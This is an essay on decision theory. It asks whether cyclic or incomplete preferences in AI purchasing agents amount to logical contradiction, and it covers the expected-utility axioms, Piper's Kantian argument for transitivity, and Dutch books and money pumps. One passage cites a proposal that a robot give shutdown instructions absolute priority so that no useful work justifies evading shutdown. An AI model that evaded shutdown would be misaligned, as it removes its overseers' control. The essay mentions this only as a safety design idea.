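# Are inconsistent preferences in AI agents a real contradiction in practical reasoning?

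## Preferences, the coherence axioms and what a contradiction is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences affect its choices, and how they ought to. Its orthodox form, expected utility theory, sets conditions on how preferences fit together. Philosophers call an agent coherent if it meets those conditions and its degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. Humans often fall short of coherence, and so do AI agents, the systems that buy, book and negotiate on people's behalf. Writers on the subject usually call such an agent's preferences "inconsistent". The word comes from logic, which raises the question of whether an agent with inconsistent preferences contradicts itself, has some other fault, or has no fault at all.

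Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent, built on a language model, to buy packing cases. Supplier A charges 104 dollars a pallet and delivers 98 per cent of its orders on time; B charges 102 dollars and delivers 95 per cent on time; C charges 100 dollars and delivers 92 per cent on time. The agent compares suppliers two at a time. If their prices are within three dollars of each other, it picks the more punctual one; otherwise it picks the cheaper one. So it picks A over B and B over C, because each pair differs by only two dollars, but it picks C over A, because C is four dollars cheaper. The agent has a good reason for each pick, but together the picks form a cycle. The cycle is not noise, because the agent would make the same three picks if it ran the comparisons again.

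Such a circle is called a preference cycle, and people have them too. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor in 1955 who is choosing among three contracts. The professor prefers the more prestigious of two posts when their salaries differ by 500 dollars, but the better-paid one when they differ by 1,000 dollars, so the preferences form a cycle.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

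The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "prefer" to mean taking one option to be more desirable or more choice-worthy than another. The formal definitions start from a weaker relation, X ≽ Y, which means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. If X ≽ Y holds but Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, it is indifferent, written X ∼ Y. If neither holds, it has a preferential gap.

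Indifference and a gap look alike from outside, since in both cases the agent has no favourite, but a small improvement to one option can tell them apart. Suppose the purchasing agent ranks neither of two further suppliers above the other. D is cheap, and E has a clean labour record. Now D takes one dollar off its price. An indifferent agent will prefer D to E, because it valued the two equally before the discount. An agent with a gap may still have no preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap: those that close once the agent looks up a missing fact, those that the agent could close in several ways, and those that it could not close at all, because the advantages on either side share no common measure.

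There is disagreement about what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, a preference is just choice behaviour or a disposition to choose. Most philosophers instead think of it as a judgment that explains the choice. The purchasing agent's preferences could therefore be either the pattern in its order log or whatever inside the system produces that pattern.

The choice between these views affects which failings an agent can have. If preference is just choice, an agent that must order from somebody always has a ranking, so its preferences seem to have no gaps. But treating the gap between D and E as indifference replaces a failure to compare with a failure of transitivity. The agent is then indifferent between the discounted D and E, and between E and the original D, yet prefers the discounted D to the original.

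### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on preferences among lotteries. A lottery is any option that yields its possible outcomes with stated probabilities. For example, an order placed with supplier A is a lottery with a 98 per cent chance that the cases arrive on the day and a 2 per cent chance that the truck is late. The notation pX + (1−p)Z means the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. X and Z may themselves be lotteries. The axioms below follow the form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), and they apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z.

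| Axiom | In words | In symbols | A violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent has a gap between cheap D and blameless E. |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over along a chain. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. |
| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that Y ∼ pX + (1−p)Z | The agent refuses any chance of toxic packaging, however small, for any saving. |
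| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. | For 0 < p ≤ 1: X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z | The agent prefers a sure 2,400 dollars to a gamble, but reverses its ranking when both lose the same 66 per cent chance of 2,400 dollars. |

Each of the four axioms can be disputed. Many philosophers deny that reason requires completeness, because they think reason governs the judgments an agent makes but does not require a judgment about every pair of options.

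Continuity looks wrong to anyone who would refuse to risk their life for 10 dollars, however small the risk. The usual reply is that the same person will cross a road to pick up a 10-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. Some designers would violate the axiom on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that a robot give an instruction to shut down lexical priority over its other tasks, so that no amount of useful work could justify evading shutdown. Such a robot would be incoherent by the standard of the four axioms.

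The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known problem for independence in 1953. Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, you can take 2,400 dollars whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, 2,400 dollars on tickets 35 to 100, and nothing on ticket 1. Many people take the sure sum. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, so one option pays 2,400 dollars on tickets 1 to 34 and the other pays 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34. Many of the same people now choose the 2,500 dollars. Under independence, the change should make no difference, because within each choice the two options pay the same on tickets 35 to 100. People who choose this way often see nothing wrong with it, because giving up a certainty seems worse to them than slightly reducing a chance that was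 already slim.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Let u be a function that assigns a real number, a utility, to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them, on the understanding that a lottery over lotteries counts as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

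X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

The function u is unique except for its scale and zero point. Any other function v that represents the same preferences has the form v = a·u + b, with a greater than zero. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit in the same way, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how preferences determine the numbers. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's number must therefore be three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, so it is 3/4 if Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, and 4 if they get 1 and 5.

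For the purchasing agent no such numbers exist. They would have to make u(A) greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), so that u(A) came out greater than itself. (Here A, B and C stand for the orders as the agent ranks them; treating each order as a lottery over late and punctual deliveries changes nothing, because its expected utility is still a single number.) The Allais choices fail in a similar way. Taking the sure sum in the first choice requires

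0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.01·u(0),

once the common 0.66·u(2,400) drops out of both sides, and taking the 2,500-dollar gamble in the second requires the same inequality with its sign reversed.

These are real contradictions, but they arise for whoever asserts that some utility function represents the agent's preferences, and the right response is to withdraw that assertion. The agent never made it, so the contradictions don't show that the agent contradicts itself.

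The theorem also does not imply that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. It shows that an agent satisfies them if and only if it can be described as maximizing expected utility. Stefánsson observes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. Only prescription involves the claim that anyone should satisfy the axioms, and that claim needs its own argument. A defender may hold that each axiom is obviously a constraint on reasonable preference, derive the axioms from the idea that a rational agent takes the means to its ends, or appeal to money pumps and Dutch books, which are sequences of trades or sets of bets that leave an incoherent agent with a sure loss. The proof supports none of these arguments. It also does not settle what capable AI systems will be like, which requires further premises about how people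 build them and what they encounter.

The theorem also doesn't describe what goes on inside an agent. Realist decision theorists take utility to measure something real, such as strength of desire, while others treat it only as a convenient summary of preferences. An agent could satisfy all four axioms without computing any expected values. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in a post on repairing inconsistent preferences, points out that present AI systems usually have no built-in utility function, since training selects them for good performance on a loss or reward function and they may not contain a copy of it.

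Finally, the axioms don't depend on what the preferences are about. A purchasing agent that always bought from the most expensive and least punctual supplier would be terrible at its job, but its preferences could still satisfy every axiom and so be coherent.

### What a contradiction is

Aristotle held that the same thing cannot both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. A contradiction is a pair of statements, a claim and its denial, that would together require this. For example, exactly one of "The truck is late" and "The truck is not late" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) distinguishes contradictions from contraries, such as "The truck is red" and "The truck is blue", which cannot both be true but can both be false. It also notes that Aristotle restricted contradiction to statements, so two words or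 two purchase orders cannot contradict each other.

The purchasing agent is reported to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The denial of "The agent prefers A to B" is "The agent does not prefer A to B". Neither of the other two reports is that denial, because each concerns a different pair of suppliers. On their face, then, all three reports can be true of one system at one moment. The agent also holds these preferences in different respects, favouring A over B for punctuality and C over A for price.

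A cycle of two options is different, because asymmetry, the principle that whoever prefers X to Y does not prefer Y to X, usually counts as part of what "prefer" means. So anyone who says that an agent, at the same time and in the same respect, prefers A to B and B to A has contradicted themselves.

To get as far with three suppliers one needs an extra step:

1. The agent prefers A to B, and B to C.
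2. So, by transitivity, it prefers A to C.
3. So, by asymmetry, it does not prefer C to A.
4. But it does prefer C to A.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so whether the argument works depends on line 2. If transitivity is a norm that agents ought to satisfy but sometimes don't, line 2 does not follow. It follows only that the agent *ought* to prefer A to C if it keeps its other two preferences. An agent that ought to do one thing and does another has not made any statement both true and false.

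The philosopher Donald Davidson took the other side. He compared preference with length. We would not know what to make of a measurement on which "longer than" was not transitive, and he thought the same of "preferred to". If he was right, line 2 does follow, but then the agent cannot have the cycle that the three reports ascribe to it. The reports cannot all be true, and the mistake lies with whoever made them rather than with the agent.

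The contradiction might also lie in the agent's judgments. If preferring A to B is judging that A is the better buy, then that judgment is true or false, and it might contradict the agent's other judgments even though the reports about the agent don't contradict each other. Whether a preference is a judgment of this kind is part of the earlier dispute over whether preferences are choices or judgments.

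### Four charges against the purchasing agent

An auditor who finds the cycle in the order log could accuse the agent of contradicting itself. This is the most serious charge, and it doesn't depend on bad consequences. If the charge is correct, the cycle is the same kind of fault as believing both that the truck is late and that it isn't, even if no order ever goes out.

The auditor could instead say that the agent breaks a requirement of rationality, which it can do without contradicting anything. Someone who intends to catch a train but refuses to leave the house has no contradictory beliefs, yet most people would still call them irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats expected utility theory as a structural requirement of this general kind, which governs how preferences fit together regardless of what they are for, and then argues separately that the requirement is binding.

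The charge that the agent will lose money through its pattern of choice differs from the earlier charges because it is a forecast. Whether it comes true depends on who trades with the agent, what they offer and how far ahead the agent looks. The cycle might cost the manufacturer a good deal if every change of supplier carries a fee, but it might cost nothing if the manufacturer places a single yearly order and makes no changes.

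The last charge faults the description of the options rather than the agent. Perhaps "supplier A" is too coarse a label, and the agent is ranking A as the punctual choice in one comparison and A as the expensive choice in another. If so, these are two different options, the log contains no preference cycle, and the other three charges do not apply.

Without further assumptions, calling an agent's preferences contradictory or irrational does not predict what it will do. A claim that they are costly is already a prediction, which an auditor can check against the accounts, and a corrected description of them may predict choices that the coarse one gets wrong. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models' decisions satisfy the four axioms, and found higher compliance in models that reason before they answer. A low score would fit any of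 the four charges, so it would not show which one applies.

The difference determines whether there is anything for training to remove. Removing a cycle means giving up some of the agent's rankings, as niplav notes. With three suppliers, reversing any one of the three picks restores a consistent order, but each reversal puts a different supplier on top, so the manufacturer can't choose between them on consistency alone.

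The distinction between preferences that could lose an agent money and preferences that are contradictory determines what counts as a defence of the agent. A developer who shows that nobody will ever offer the costly trades has answered the objection about money, but still has to address the objection about contradiction.

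## The view that a preference cycle is a logical contradiction

Anyone who regards transitivity as only a norm can resist the argument that a preference cycle is a contradiction. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Adrian Piper (2013) defends a Kantian conception of reason and argues that nobody who understands what a preference is can reject transitivity. On her view, to rank A above B and B above C is already to rank A above C. If she is right, the auditor's most serious charge against the purchasing agent is correct.

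### Savage's remark

She starts from a remark by Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose axioms for choice under uncertainty became a standard form of decision theory. Savage imagines someone pointing out to him that he has preferred F to G, G to H, and H to F. He writes that he feels uncomfortable in much the same way as when he learns that some of his beliefs contradict each other. He finds it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. Looking at them side by side, he finds that "at least one among them is not a preference at all", then adds "at any rate not any more".

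This is one man's introspection, and it doesn't explain the discomfort. Piper wants to explain it. She holds that our only clear notion of inconsistency is the one in classical logic, so if a cycle is inconsistent, we should be able to write it down as a contradiction. The usual notation doesn't show one. "F > H" and "H > F" are different sentences, so a logician would replace them with the letters P and Q, which contradict each other no more than "It is raining" and "It is Tuesday" do. In the companion volume, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* (2013), she concedes that H > F does not by logic alone imply the denial of F > H, so in this notation the cycle and the rule of transitivity could all be true together.

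Decision theorists usually respond by laying down transitivity as an axiom for ideally rational choosers. Piper finds this unsatisfying, because the axiom keeps cycles out of the theory while real choosers go on producing them. Nobody needs an axiom to keep a truck from being both late and not late. If decision theory can exclude cycles only by decree, then what reason requires and what logic requires have come apart, and she thinks the theory loses its authority as a result. (A theorist who instead rescues every cycle by reinterpreting the choices leaves transitivity with nothing to exclude, which she thinks is no better.)

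### Writing the agent into the notation

Piper blames the sign ">". Decision theorists borrowed it from arithmetic, where it relates numbers and doesn't involve anyone's attitudes. They read "F > G" as "F is preferred to G", a passive that omits whoever has the preference. The agent appears only in the prose around the formulas. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017), for example, introduces Savage's relation as a relation over acts, then explains in words that it represents the preferences of an idealized rational agent.

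The omission matters because attitudes don't follow the same rules as numbers. Since 5 is greater than 3 and 3 is greater than 2, 5 is greater than 2, whatever anyone thinks. But if Gladys prefers rice and vegetables to stir-fry, it doesn't follow that she prefers each on its own to stir-fry, because she may want them only in combination. Piper even admits that it is hard to see why preferring peaches to pears and pears to cherries should imply preferring peaches to cherries. So anyone who proposes a transitivity rule for preferences has to say what a chooser must be like for the rule to hold.

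Her own notation for "w prefers x to y" is

Pw(x.~y)

Here P stands for preference, w for the chooser, the dot for "and", and the tilde for "not" rather than indifference. Read literally, the formula means that w selects x and rejects y. Piper answers readers who find "rejects" too strong by suggesting they try telling a lover they have just jilted that preferring someone else doesn't imply rejecting him.

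The ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" apply to the options inside a single pair of brackets and to whole P-statements. Piper's No-Trespass Rule forbids taking an option out of one pair of brackets and combining it with an option from another. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C has rejected B in the first comparison and selected it in the second. Without the rule, the calculus would imply that this person wants both B and not-B, and every ranking of three things would be contradictory.

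She then sets out criteria that a preference must meet in order to be genuine. Three of them do the work in her argument:

Asymmetry: Pw(x.~y) → ~Pw(y.~x)

Irreflexivity: ~Pw(x.~x)

Transitivity: [Pw(x.~y) . Pw(y.~z)] → Pw(x.~z)

The arrow means "if … then". Irreflexivity means that nobody prefers a thing to itself. Piper adds two further criteria, connectivity and ordinality. Connectivity is her name for completeness. Ordinality requires transitive and asymmetric preferences to put the alternatives in a line, with one at the bottom. She takes the criteria together to state a conceptual truth about what it means to have a genuine preference.

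### The derivation

With w as the purchasing agent and x, y and z as suppliers A, B and C, the argument from transitivity and asymmetry runs like this in her notation:

| Line | Statement | In words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [Pw(x.~y) . Pw(y.~z)] → Pw(x.~z) | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. | Premise: transitivity |
| 2 | Pw(x.~y) . Pw(y.~z) . Pw(z.~x) | It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. | Premise: the cycle |
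| 3 | Pw(x.~y) . Pw(y.~z) | It prefers A to B and B to C. | Line 2 |
| 4 | Pw(x.~z) | It prefers A to C. | Lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | Pw(x.~z) . Pw(z.~x) | It prefers A to C and C to A. | Lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Pw(x.~z) → ~Pw(z.~x) | If it prefers A to C, it does not prefer C to A. | Premise: asymmetry |
| 7 | ~Pw(z.~x) | It does not prefer C to A. | Lines 4 and 6 |
| 8 | Pw(z.~x) . ~Pw(z.~x) | It does and does not prefer C to A. | Lines 5 and 7 |

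The derivation is valid, and line 8 is a plain contradiction, but the notation has not contributed anything yet. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff once sent Piper a very similar derivation in the standard notation. She rejected it because, if its statements are replaced with single letters, the contradiction remains but preference and transitivity no longer appear. The same is true of the eight lines above. If each P-statement is replaced with a single letter, line 8 still follows, so the derivation never uses what is inside the brackets. The No-Trespass Rule guarantees this, because it forbids combining the brackets' contents.

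The notation does its work in a longer derivation, which Piper builds around a forgetful man called Rex.

### Rex and the memory condition

Rex compares three options two at a time. He ranks x over y, and then y over z. By the time he comes to the last pair, he has forgotten his earlier rankings, and he ranks z over x.

Piper applies transitivity to these rankings two at a time. From y over z and z over x, it follows that Rex prefers y to x. From z over x and x over y, it follows that he prefers z to y. From x over y and y over z, it follows that he prefers x to z. Add his three original rankings, and he prefers every option to every other. He now prefers x to y and y to x, so one more use of transitivity gives

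Pw(x.~x)

This violates irreflexivity, since Rex prefers x to itself. Both occurrences of x are also inside one pair of brackets, where the rules of logic apply to them, and "x and not x" has the form of a contradiction. In standard notation, the same preference would be written "x > x", which looks false but not contradictory. Piper holds that irreflexivity is the form the law of non-contradiction takes for preferences, and therefore that a chooser who violates it breaks a law of logic.

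Volume I concludes that Rex cannot count as having ranked the options, even though he has produced a cyclical ordering, because if every option outranks every other, none of them outranks anything. He has the concept of one thing ranking above another, but he applies it so indiscriminately that it no longer sorts the options.

Piper derives two conditions on a chooser from cases like this. The chooser must have a stable concept of ranking superiority, meaning they can form the idea that one thing ranks above another and apply it consistently over a series of comparisons. While comparing two alternatives, the chooser must also remember how they rank against the third. Rex fails the memory condition. Wallace, a man described in Volume I, remembers every comparison but has no concept of ranking superiority, so he doesn't prefer anything to anything else.

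The argument is strongest for a chooser who meets both conditions. She has ranked x over y, and she still has that ranking in mind when she ranks y over z. All three are then in order, and she has no further decision to make about x and z. Similarly, someone who writes Anna's name above Ben's and Ben's above Clara's has already written Anna's above Clara's. Volume I understands the "if … then" in transitivity this way, so that ranking F over G and G over H is also ranking F over H. This also explains Savage's discomfort. A cycle depends on forgetting an earlier ranking, and when Savage considered his three preferences together, he remembered them all and no longer held one of them.

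### What the cycle implies without transitivity

Logicians show that a set of statements is consistent by describing a case in which all of them are true. Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and "prefers" holds of exactly three pairs: A over B, B over C, and C over A. All three statements of the cycle are then true. Asymmetry holds too, because none of the pairs occurs in reverse. Irreflexivity holds because no option is paired with itself, and connectivity holds because the agent ranks every pair of different options. Only transitivity fails, because it requires A over C, which is not one of the three pairs. The relation "beats" has the same structure in rock, paper, scissors.

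So neither line 8 nor Pw(x.~x) follows from the cycle without transitivity as a premise, even if we assume asymmetry, irreflexivity and connectivity. Piper wouldn't deny this, since she writes that she doesn't need transitivity to be a truth of logic. She adds that if it were one, cyclical orderings would be impossible, which would be bad because actual agents sometimes produce them.

Piper claims that transitivity is part of the concept of preference, and the model does not refute that. "Tom is a married bachelor" isn't contradictory in form either. A logician could write down a model in which Tom has both the property labelled "married" and the property labelled "bachelor", but this would show only that the label "bachelor" no longer had its usual meaning. Piper can likewise say that the relation between the three options in the model isn't preference. The question is then whether transitivity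 is part of the meaning of "prefers" in the way that being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor".

One of her arguments for a close tie fails. She claims that transitivity is logically equivalent to acyclicity, the principle that whoever prefers x to y and y to z does not prefer z to x. If she were right, anyone who found cycles unintelligible would also have to accept transitivity. She supports the claim with a truth table that assigns "true" to an option when the chooser selects it and "false" when the chooser rejects it, and keeps the assignments fixed across comparisons. But y would have to be false in the first comparison and true in the second, so the "if" part of both principles can never be true, and both principles are true by default. The same table would also make "If w prefers x to y and y to z, then w prefers z to x" true by default, which is the reverse of what she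 wants. The table combines options from different brackets, which the No-Trespass Rule was meant to prevent. The two principles are not equivalent, because a buyer who prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having a cycle.

Connectivity is awkward to include on her list alongside transitivity. If it were part of the concept of a preference, an agent that couldn't compare cheap supplier D with blameless supplier E would have no genuine preferences among its suppliers, even if it ranked all the others easily. Savage did not treat connectivity as true by definition. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* quotes him as feeling "some temptation" to allow that some pairs of acts are incomparable, and as guessing that the idea would prove a blind alley, because the theory would lose much of its power and gain little realism. These are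 considerations about what makes a good theory, and they would be irrelevant if the concept of a preference already included connectivity. There may still be a stronger case for transitivity, but its appearance in the same definition isn't enough to make that case.

### Whether the concept of preference includes transitivity

The two conditions on a chooser explain transitivity only if superiority means a position in a single order, such as a place on a list. If it means winning a comparison between two things, memory and a stable concept of superiority aren't enough. A football fan can remember that the Reds beat the Blues and the Blues beat the Greens, and use the word "beat" consistently, without concluding that the Reds beat the Greens. Piper's first condition must therefore require that the chooser is already arranging the options in one order. But whether preferring has to involve such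 an ordering is the question in dispute, so the condition can't also be evidence that it does.

Suppose the purchasing agent reads its own order log before every comparison. The log shows that it picked A over B and B over C, but it still picks C over A because its rule goes by price for that pair. Piper writes that a cyclical "preference" depends on failing to remember all three alternatives simultaneously, but this agent's cycle doesn't. The agent also differs from Clyde, a character in Volume I who changes all his priorities from one moment to the next, because its rule stays the same. Piper might compare it to Wallace and say that it lacks the concept of ranking superiority. But it applies one standard to every pair, and the only reason to deny it the concept is that its picks form a circle.

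Piper's closest example to the purchasing agent is Gertrude, who is choosing ice cream. Gertrude prefers chocolate to vanilla because it is sweeter, vanilla to coffee because she likes the taste better, and coffee to chocolate because it is smoother. Piper says this isn't a typical cycle, since Gertrude prefers each flavour only because of some property, and advises Gertrude to rank the properties. If sweetness comes before taste and taste before texture, then chocolate comes first, vanilla second and coffee last. The manufacturer could give the purchasing agent similar advice. If punctuality comes strictly first, the order is A, B, C, and if price comes strictly first, it is C, B, A.

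Until Gertrude takes this advice, Piper counts her as formally self-contradictory and writes her state as Ps(a.~a), meaning that Gertrude selects chocolate and rejects it. But the formula leaves out that she wants chocolate for its sweetness and doesn't want it for its texture. She has yet to decide how much each property matters, which is a different problem from contradicting herself. The purchasing agent is harder for Piper to accommodate, because it has already decided how price trades off against punctuality, and that decision produces the cycle.

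Treating "x and not x" as the content of a preference also depends on reading every comparison as a selection joined to a rejection, and one of Piper's examples shows a problem with that reading. Victor prefers "beans or vegetables" to "beans or rice". By the rules that hold inside the brackets, he selects beans or vegetables and rejects both beans and rice, so he really prefers vegetables. But suppose that the cook decides which of the two foods in an offer Victor gets, and that Victor likes beans best, vegetables second and rice least. He will have the same preference between the offers, but he won't be rejecting beans, his favourite. People can prefer one option to another without rejecting everything in the less favoured one. So a chooser who somehow ranked x above itself would have made a nonsensical comparison, but it's less clear that they would have selected x and rejected it.

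### Contradictory preferences, or no preferences

Suppose, even so, that transitivity is part of the concept of preference. Piper then claims both that the cyclical agent's ranking is logically self-contradictory and that the agent has no genuine preferences among the three options. It is difficult to maintain both claims. Since transitivity is a criterion of genuine preferences, we can apply it to Rex's rankings in the derivation only if those rankings are genuine preferences. But assuming that they are leads to an absurdity, so the proper conclusion is that they weren't all genuine.

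On this reading, the argument proves that nobody can have three genuine preferences in a circle, and anyone who reports that somebody does is contradicting themselves. That is close to Davidson's position. According to a footnote in Volume I, her defence of transitivity is essentially the one Davidson gave with J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955.

Piper keeps both claims by separating preferring from selecting. She points out that the contradiction doesn't prevent an agent from selecting A over B, then B over C, then C over A, just as it doesn't prevent a speaker from asserting something and later denying it. The contradiction lies in what the selections purport to express. The purchasing agent's order log would then resemble the testimony of a witness who says both that the truck was late and that it wasn't, which gives the court no information about the truck.

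The strength of this comparison depends on how alike preferences and beliefs are. Piper notes that when a speaker asserts something and then denies it, a charitable listener will suppose that she has changed her mind, and a less charitable one that she is speaking irrationally. An auditor who took the charitable view of Rex, the purchasing agent, would be wrong, because Rex would repeat all three picks tomorrow. *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper's 2014 reply to Gustafsson, argues that a cycle of choices can arise only over time. In Volume I, she goes further than calling the speaker irrational. She says we may conclude that someone who voices contradictory beliefs has no intelligible belief at all, and that someone who selects in a circle lacks the concept of a genuine preference.

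That seems too strong even for beliefs. Whenever he loads a certain truck, a clerk might believe that it is refrigerated, and whenever he writes the invoice, he might believe that it isn't, without ever noticing the conflict. Each belief explains much of what he does, so it would be strange to say that he has no beliefs about the truck. Logicians who study belief allow for such people: "He believes it" and "He believes the opposite" can both be true of the same person. Piper rejects these logics as a model for preference because they have to admit contradictory beliefs to stay consistent themselves, whereas decision theory claims to show what consistent practical reasoning is. But a theory of how people should reason can make that claim and still allow for people who reason badly. If cyclical preferences are like the clerk's beliefs, they are all real preferences, and the fault is in how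 they fit together.

It is also harder to find a contradiction in the purchasing agent's three preferences than in the clerk's two beliefs. The beliefs can't both be true, because the truck either is or isn't refrigerated. The agent can act on each of its preferences when only two suppliers are on offer, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A. When all three are on offer, it has no best choice, because whichever supplier it takes, it prefers another. But that doesn't make any statement both true and false.

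A preference cycle yields such a statement only if we treat the preferences as judgments that A is a better buy than B, B than C, and C than A. If "better buy than" is transitive, those judgments can't all be true, and an agent that makes all three has made the same kind of mistake as the clerk. This is the strongest version of the charge, but it isn't quite Piper's own, because she holds that the objects of preference are often things, such as rice or charcoal, and can't always be turned into statements. It also takes transitivity from the meaning of "better", which leaves open whether "prefer" is transitive too. And it applies only to agents whose preferences are judgments of this kind. If the purchasing agent's preferences are just dispositions to place orders, they aren't claims about the suppliers and so can't be false.

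The manufacturer has a practical interest in whether the agent has contradictory preferences or none. If they are contradictory, someone must decide which to give up, as Savage did when he reversed one of his. If the agent has none, none of its three picks is evidence of which supplier it favours. But it is hard to believe that an agent has no preferences when it takes A over B every time, for a reason anyone can state. This view also implies that an agent that stopped picking C over A would gain two preferences, A over B and B over C, though it made those two picks exactly as before. Savage himself claimed less. He found that one of his three was not a preference "any more", which allows that it had been one until he compared it with the others.

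## What Dutch books and money pumps show

The manufacturer may care less about whether its purchasing agent contradicts itself than about whether someone could exploit the agent's preferences to take the manufacturer's money. A bookmaker could do this with a set of bets, called a Dutch book, and a trader could do it with a series of swaps, called a money pump. Philosophers disagree about whether the loss itself is the problem with such an agent or only reveals a deeper fault. If there is a deeper fault, the agent could have it even if it never meets a bookmaker or trader.

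### Two tickets for $1.02

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the Dutch book argument in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave another version in 1937. Both treated a degree of belief, or credence, as a price. If a ticket pays $1 when a statement is true and nothing when it is false, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in the statement values the ticket at 30 cents and will buy or sell it at that price.

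The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* works through a book with two tickets. Let S be the statement that Friday's truck will be late, and suppose the agent has a credence of 0.51 in both S and not-S. It will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if S is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends $1.02 to get back $1, a loss it could have worked out before Friday. The agent also loses if its credences add up to less than 1. With 0.49 in each statement, it would sell both tickets for 98 cents and then owe the buyer $1.

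A bookmaker can do the same to any agent whose credences break the rules of probability. Under those rules, no credence is below 0, a logical truth gets 1, and if two statements can't both be true, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of the credences in each. In the survey *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek points out that this result would prove little if agents who keep the rules could be exploited too. The argument therefore also needs the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent whose credences obey the rules, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. For example, an agent with credence 0.51 in S and 0.49 in not-S pays $1 for a pair of bets that is certain to return $1.

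### Three swaps for $3

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in 1955. According to *History of the Term Dutch Book*, a bibliography, they credited the idea to Norman Dalkey. Their example is a job candidate, Mr S, whose preferences form the same cycle as those of the professor with the three contracts. The posts are a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. As Piper retells it in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, a reply to Gustafsson, Mr S bribes the head of department to replace the assistant post with the associate one, then pays a second bribe to replace that with the full professorship. Once he starts to miss the extra $1,000 in salary, he pays a third to get the assistant post back.

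A broker could do this to the purchasing agent. Suppose the agent holds a contract with A for a hundred pallets, and the broker charges $1 a swap. That is one cent a pallet, too little to change how the agent ranks any two suppliers.

| Agent gives up | Agent gets | Why it accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C is about four dollars a pallet cheaper. | $1 |
| C | B | The prices are close and B is more punctual. | $2 |
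| B | A | The prices are close and A is more punctual. | $3 |

The agent now has the contract it began with and is $3 poorer. The broker can start again whenever he likes.

### Whether the loss is the fault

Read literally, both arguments are warnings about losing money, and weak ones. An agent that never meets a bookmaker loses nothing, and one that does can decline to bet. Hájek compares the danger with that of dying painfully in Venice. You can avoid such a death by never going there, but that is a reason to stay away only if it is likely to happen. Some gambles are also worse than a sure loss, since a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars is worse than losing a penny for certain.

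A sure loss doesn't require anyone to be at fault. In one of Hájek's examples, Jack has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow and Jill has a credence of 0.4. You can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains from Jack for 30 cents, sell the same kind of ticket to Jill for 40 cents, and keep ten cents whatever the weather. Together, Jack and Jill are certain to lose money, though they only disagree about the chance of rain. A manufacturer that ran two purchasing agents with different but sensible forecasts would be in the same position.

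*Scotching Dutch Books?* (Hájek, 2005) also presents a mirror image of the argument. An agent that values the two tickets at $1.02 together will sell them for that price as well as buy them. If it sells them, it pays out only $1 and makes a certain two cents. If a possible sure loss counts against the agent's credences, a possible sure gain ought to count in their favour. The argument can be repaired by including bets at prices better than the agent's own, which it will also accept. A coherent agent that values each of two tickets at 50 cents will buy them at 49 cents each, and if one of them is bound to pay out $1, it also makes a certain two cents. Coherent and incoherent agents can therefore both have sure gains, but only incoherent agents can have sure losses at prices they find acceptable.

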